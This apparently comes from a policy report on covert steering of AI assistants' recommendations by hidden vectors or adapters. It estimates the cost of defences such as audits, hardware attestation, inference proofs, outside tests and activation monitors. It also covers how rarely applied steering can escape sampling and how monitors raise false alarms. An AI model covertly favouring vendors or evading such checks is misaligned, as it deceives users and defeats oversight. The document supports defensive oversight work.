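A customer who suspects steering may be able to show that a service favours one vendor, but usually cannot show why. Courts could therefore shift the burden of proof to the company that runs the service. Once a customer or consumer group produced strong statistical evidence of favouritism, the company would have to supply its manifest and logs. If it refused, the court could presume that it had steered the answers.

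The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers software sold after 9 December 2026, contains a similar rule. If a defendant fails to disclose evidence when a court orders it to, the court presumes the product was defective. But the directive compensates individuals for injury, damaged property and lost data, so a small firm steered into buying the wrong accounting package could not use it. Legislators would have to extend the presumption to hidden commercial steering, and require claimants to show enough evidence first that a company would not have to open its records after every unlucky run of recommendations.

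## What the defences would cost a provider

Several of the defences use almost no computing, though a company told to produce manifests, logs or proofs will probably object that it cannot afford them. Others have large overheads. Confidential hardware can cut a server's output by more than a third, and proving an answer can take about a hundred times as much computing as generating it, but a provider doesn't have to prove every answer.

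Each defence is priced for the same hypothetical service so that the costs can be compared. The company running it rents 1,000 Nvidia H100 GPUs, keeps them busy all year and answers 100 million questions a day. These figures are assumptions, as are all staffing levels, wages and fees. The overheads are measured unless marked otherwise, and the GPU prices come from published sources.

### The price of a GPU-hour

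When a defence slows the GPUs down, its annual cost is

GPUs × share of throughput lost × hourly price × 8,760

where 8,760 is the number of hours in a year. At an illustrative $3 an hour, each 1% of lost throughput costs about $263,000 a year.

The price in late November was close to that. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) put the H100 at $2.95 an hour on 28 November. At that price, the year's GPU bill is $25.8 million, and each 1% of it is about $258,000. An index described in SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* gives a similar price of $2.82. It combines prices from large clouds, smaller specialists and marketplaces with a survey of contracts.

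Other measures differ more. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that completed rentals averaged $2.74 an hour in mid-October, while the median advertised rate was $3.53. IntuitionLabs' *Data Center GPU Pricing 2026* (2026) found rates from $1.38 on small marketplaces to $12.29 at the biggest cloud providers, with Google's list price at about $11.06. A company renting 1,000 GPUs is unlikely to pay the list price, so $2.95 seems reasonable for the main estimate.

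Prices for newer chips are less settled. SemiAnalysis lists the B200 at $3.68 in an entry dated April 2026, but the implied price in late November was $9.52. The two prices differ in date and method, and a B200 does more work per hour than an H100, so neither can simply replace $2.95 in the formula.

The estimate assumes that an engineer costs $300,000 a year, or $150 an hour, including taxes, benefits and overheads. Security engineers at a leading AI company may cost considerably more.

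### Notices, approvals and outside audits

Notices and a public register need hardly any computing. An engineer has to add flags and reason codes to the serving code, and somebody has to write the register entries and deal with complaints. If this work takes the equivalent of 0.5 to 2 full-time employees, it costs $150,000 to $600,000 a year.

Access controls need more people. At 200 changes a week and 20 minutes per review, reviewers spend about 3,470 hours a year, at a cost of $520,000. If vectors and adapters raise the average review time to an hour, the cost rises to $1.56 million. Adding one to three security engineers to maintain the inventory, hold the keys and cover emergencies brings the total to between $820,000 and $2.46 million.

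Engineers may resent the delays from review more than the expense, but those delays waste little computing time. If a fault idles all 1,000 GPUs and review delays the repair by three hours, the company loses $8,850 of GPU time. The harm to users and the company's reputation could be far greater.

About four changes a week apply to certain requests or favour a third party. An outside auditor who examined only those would review about 208 a year. At an assumed $300 an hour, this would cost about $125,000 a year if each change takes two hours and $499,000 if each takes a full day.

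A customer that wants its own isolated copy of a model has to reserve GPUs around the clock. One H100, enough for an 8-billion-parameter model, costs about $26,000 a year. A trillion-parameter model needs at least 13, so the customer would probably rent two eight-GPU servers for about $413,000 a year. The customer also needs somebody to test updates and install security fixes, at an assumed cost of $75,000 to $600,000.

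### Attestation

The cost of attestation depends mostly on how much confidential mode slows the GPUs. The OpenPcc prototype lost 3.78% of its throughput, which would cost this service $977,000 a year. Guo and colleagues cite a loss of about 20% on H100s, which would cost $5.2 million a year. The smallest loss in the tests by Schambach and colleagues was 35%, or $9.0 million a year. Their largest loss, 62.8%, came from a server handling one request at a time, which a busy service would avoid.

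For large losses, the formula understates what it would cost to keep serving every customer. If each GPU delivers 65% of its former output, the company needs 1,000 / 0.65, or about 1,538 GPUs, to answer the same questions. The extra 538 cost $13.9 million, compared with the formula's $9.0 million. They may also be hard to find, since SemiAnalysis recorded on-demand H100s as sold out from February to April 2026.

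Engineers have to build the measured software images, publish releases and keep the verification service running. With two to five engineers on this work, the total cost ranges from $1.6 million a year in the low case to $11.8 million in the high case, which uses the 35% loss and adds an assumed 5% surcharge for confidential machines.

### Proofs

If a provider proves a share s of its answers, and each proof takes m times as much computing as generating the answer, the annual cost of proving is

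s × m × annual GPU bill

Song's measured ratio for a small model was about 103. At that ratio, proving 1% of answers would cost $26.6 million, slightly more than running the service, and proving one in 10,000 would cost $266,000.

The smaller share would be enough to expose the accounting vector. If one question in 10,000 concerns accounting software, this service answers 10,000 such questions a day, and on average one of those answers would get a proof. If an outsider chooses the answers and the random samples after the provider has committed to its records, about three days of proofs would give a 95% chance of exposing the vector. If the vector affected only ten answers a day, reaching the same chance would take about eight years. A large service can find common steering cheaply, but rare steering requires many more proofs or an auditor who knows which subject to check.

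Song estimates that proving would be 6.6 times as expensive if a proof were guaranteed to catch faults affecting 10% of the computation, rather than 50%. Proving one answer in 10,000 would then cost roughly $1.8 million a year, and the guarantee would still not cover a steering vector applied at a single layer.

The provider also has to record each computation in case someone asks for a proof. Guo and colleagues found that recording reduced their own system's throughput by 0.3% to 1.0%, a loss that would cost this service $78,000 to $258,000. Their system stores about a kilobyte per token. At an assumed 500 tokens per answer, that is 50 terabytes a day, though the provider can delete the records after the deadline for requesting an audit. If Song's more detailed records slow the service by the same amount, and two to five engineers maintain the system, the total is $940,000 when the provider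 proves one answer in 10,000 and $28.4 million when it proves one in 100.

Guo and colleagues call the cost of their system's audits negligible because they have in mind services that answer billions of questions a day. This service answers 100 million. Auditing 3,000 answers a day, each at 400 to 900 times the normal running time, would add 1.2% to 2.7% to its computing time. If the confidential processors that run the audits cost as much per hour as a GPU, that comes to $310,000 to $698,000 a year. If the same GPUs instead answered 10 million longer questions a day, each audit would take ten times as long and cost ten times as much.

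### Outside tests and internal monitors

A tester who checks 200 product categories needs about 70,000 answers, or 35 million tokens if each answer is 500 tokens long. At assumed prices of $1 to $15 per million tokens, one round costs $35 to $525. A year of testing costs between $420, for monthly rounds at the low price, and about $192,000, for daily rounds at the high price.

For an open-weight model, the tester also has to run a reference copy. Ornn's *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference*, from September 2026, estimates that running such models on rented hardware costs $0.12 to $0.35 per million output tokens if the hardware is in constant use. At that rate, the same 35 million tokens would cost between $4 and $12, although a tester whose GPUs sit idle between rounds would pay more. Most of the cost is therefore wages. The total is about $150,000 to $800,000, assuming that designing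 questions and checking suspicious results takes the work of half an employee to two employees.

Falling prices may not help testers as much as they help other customers. The average price of paid model use fell 39% between October and November, according to EconoTimes' *Paid AI Model Use Climbed 79% as Average Prices Fell in November* (2026). That average is weighted by tokens, so it can fall when customers switch to cheaper models. Testers can't switch, because they have to buy answers from the model they suspect, whatever its price.

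Internal monitors also need little computing power. Fonseca Rivera and Africa needed 30 GPU-hours to train a model to report injected vectors, which would cost less than $90. A probe that reads activations adds almost no arithmetic, but the hooks that capture those activations might slow the server. An assumed slowdown of 0.1% to 1% would cost $26,000 to $258,000 a year.

Investigating alarms could cost far more. A probe that wrongly flags 4.2% of ordinary requests would raise 4.2 million false alarms a day on this service. At one minute each, reading them would cost $10.5 million a day. The security team would instead investigate only unusual clusters of alarms on one subject. If this takes two to ten hours a day, and maintaining the system takes half to all of one engineer's time, monitoring would cost about $285,000 to $1.1 million a year.

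### Low and high cases

All the set-up costs in the table are assumed. Except for the auditor's, each is $300,000 multiplied by the number of engineer-years the work might take, which ranges from a quarter for a small isolated copy to 15 for proofs.

| Defence | Set-up cost | Running cost per year | Who pays first | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notices and register | $0.15–0.6 million | $0.15–0.6 million | Provider | In use for some safeguards |
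| Access controls | $0.3–1.5 million | $0.8–2.5 million | Provider | In use for other software |
| Outside auditor | $0.05–0.2 million | $0.12–0.5 million | Provider | Possible now, but needs agreed standards |
| Isolated copy for one customer | $0.08–0.6 million | $0.1–1.0 million | Customer | In use |
| Hardware attestation | $0.9–3 million | $1.6–11.8 million | Provider | In use at Apple; limited elsewhere |
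| Proofs | $1.5–4.5 million | $0.9–28.4 million | Provider | Prototypes |
| Outside tests | $0.15–0.3 million | $0.15–0.8 million | Tester | In use by researchers |
| Internal monitors | $0.15–0.6 million | $0.3–1.1 million | Provider | Experimental against hidden vectors |

Notices, access controls, an auditor and monitors together cost $1.4 million to $4.7 million a year, or 5% to 18% of this company's GPU bill. Most of that is wages, which grow much more slowly than the number of GPUs. For a service with 10,000 GPUs and the same number of weekly changes, the share is 0.6% to 2.7%. For a host with 100 GPUs, even the low estimate would be about half the GPU bill, though such a host would probably make fewer changes. A rule requiring the same staff at every company would favour the largest ones.

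Attestation and proofs overlap, so a provider would probably not buy both. In the low case, a company of this size could afford either. In the high case, attestation would cost nearly half as much as the GPUs, and proofs would more than double the company's spending.

### The assumption that changes the ranking most

The estimate depends more on the share of answers the provider proves than on any other number. If the provider proves one answer in 100, proofs are by far the most expensive defence. If every other figure is at its low value, proofs are the second most expensive at one answer in 10,000, after attestation, and the third most expensive at one in 100,000, after attestation and access controls.

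The computing costs of proofs and attestation are equal when 103 times the share of answers proved equals the share of throughput lost to confidential mode. If confidential mode reduces throughput by 20%, the costs are equal when the provider proves about one answer in 500. If it reduces throughput by 3.78%, they are equal at about one answer in 2,700.

The price of a GPU affects the total costs more than the ranking of the defences. At Google's list price, the annual GPU bill would be $96.9 million, but attestation, proofs and access controls would remain the three most expensive defences in the low case, in that order. At $1.38 an hour, proofs would become slightly cheaper than access controls because proofs use more computing and fewer people.

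Spare capacity could make a bigger difference, because the estimate treats every GPU as busy. The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* reports that some companies have more GPUs than they can use. Running a defence on idle GPUs costs a company only the rent it could have earned on them. Proofs suit such a company particularly well. Song's system produces them in the background after the customer has received the answer, so the company can leave the work until demand is low, such as at night. Attestation, by contrast, slows the server even at the busiest hour.

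### Costs without an invoice

Every auditor, reviewer and log is another way for a company's trade secrets to leak. Hashes and zero-knowledge proofs reduce the risk, but even a failed proof can reveal something. Song points out that in earlier systems, whether the provider could produce a proof depended on the model's hidden activations, so someone who sent enough questions could learn about those activations from which proofs failed. Song's design avoids this but does not yet fully hide the model's general architecture. The cost of these leaks is hard to estimate because it depends on what competitors already know.

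Anthropic argued that if notices made its safeguards easier to probe, it would have to widen its filters. Honest users would then get more refusals and weaker answers. This is a much stronger objection to detailed public notices than to private audits, because an auditor bound to secrecy can check the same safeguard without giving much help to people trying to evade it.

Attestation can slow the response to an incident, because engineers cannot log in to a locked server and each repair needs a new measured release. Restoring an approved earlier version won't help if that version has the same fault.

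Dependence on one chip maker may be the largest hidden cost. Guo and colleagues note that confidential GPUs tie a provider to particular Nvidia hardware, and that services built on Google's TPUs, Amazon's Inferentia or Huawei's Ascend would need an expensive redesign. If losing the option to switch made this company pay 10% more for its GPUs (an assumed figure), it would spend another $2.6 million a year, more than the total cost of attestation in the low case. Song's proofs don't rely on a chip maker's keys, so a provider could reasonably pay somewhat more for them.

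### Who bears the cost and who benefits

The provider pays most of these costs first and would like to pass them on to customers. This service gives 36.5 billion answers a year. In the low case, notices, access controls, an auditor and monitors would together cost about $38 per million answers, compared with $708 for the GPUs. Attestation in the high case would add $324 per million. A business customer would barely notice the $38 but might well change supplier over the $324.

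Providers are in a poor position to raise prices. Phillips (2026) reports in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* that GPU rents rose during 2026 while token prices plunged, so providing AI costs more than customers pay for it, and the gap is growing. Ara Kharazian, an economist at the payments company Ramp, told Phillips that the businesses using AI most heavily were also slowing their spending the fastest. If only one provider adopted expensive defences, it could lose customers to a cheaper rival whose answers look just as good. A legal duty on every provider would remove that disadvantage, at least among companies the law can reach.

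Users receive most of the benefit of these defences. On this service, a vector that raised one accounting vendor's share from 50% to 62% would produce about 445,000 extra recommendations a year. If a tenth of them led to a purchase, and each purchase earned the operator $40 in commission and cost the buyer €200 in unnecessary expense, the operator would gain about $1.8 million and the buyers would lose €8.9 million. Spending $1.4 million to prevent that loss would be worthwhile for the buyers as a group, but an operator that planned to install the vector would lose the $1.4 million and the commission.

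The defences pay for themselves if the chance that this provider would steer its users in this way exceeds about 16% a year, assuming that one euro equals one dollar and that the defences always work. Nobody has good evidence of the true figure, and it may be much lower at a company with a reputation to protect. The calculation also covers only one vector and one product. Adding other products, or political and medical advice, would justify spending more, although the harm there is much harder to express in dollars.

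The monitoring that would reveal a hidden vector can also help an honest provider find a faulty server or a bad update before customers complain. A company may therefore find access controls and regular tests worth paying for even if it considers covert steering unlikely. Proofs and attestation are less useful day to day, so their cost is harder to justify unless customers will pay for the evidence or a law requires it.
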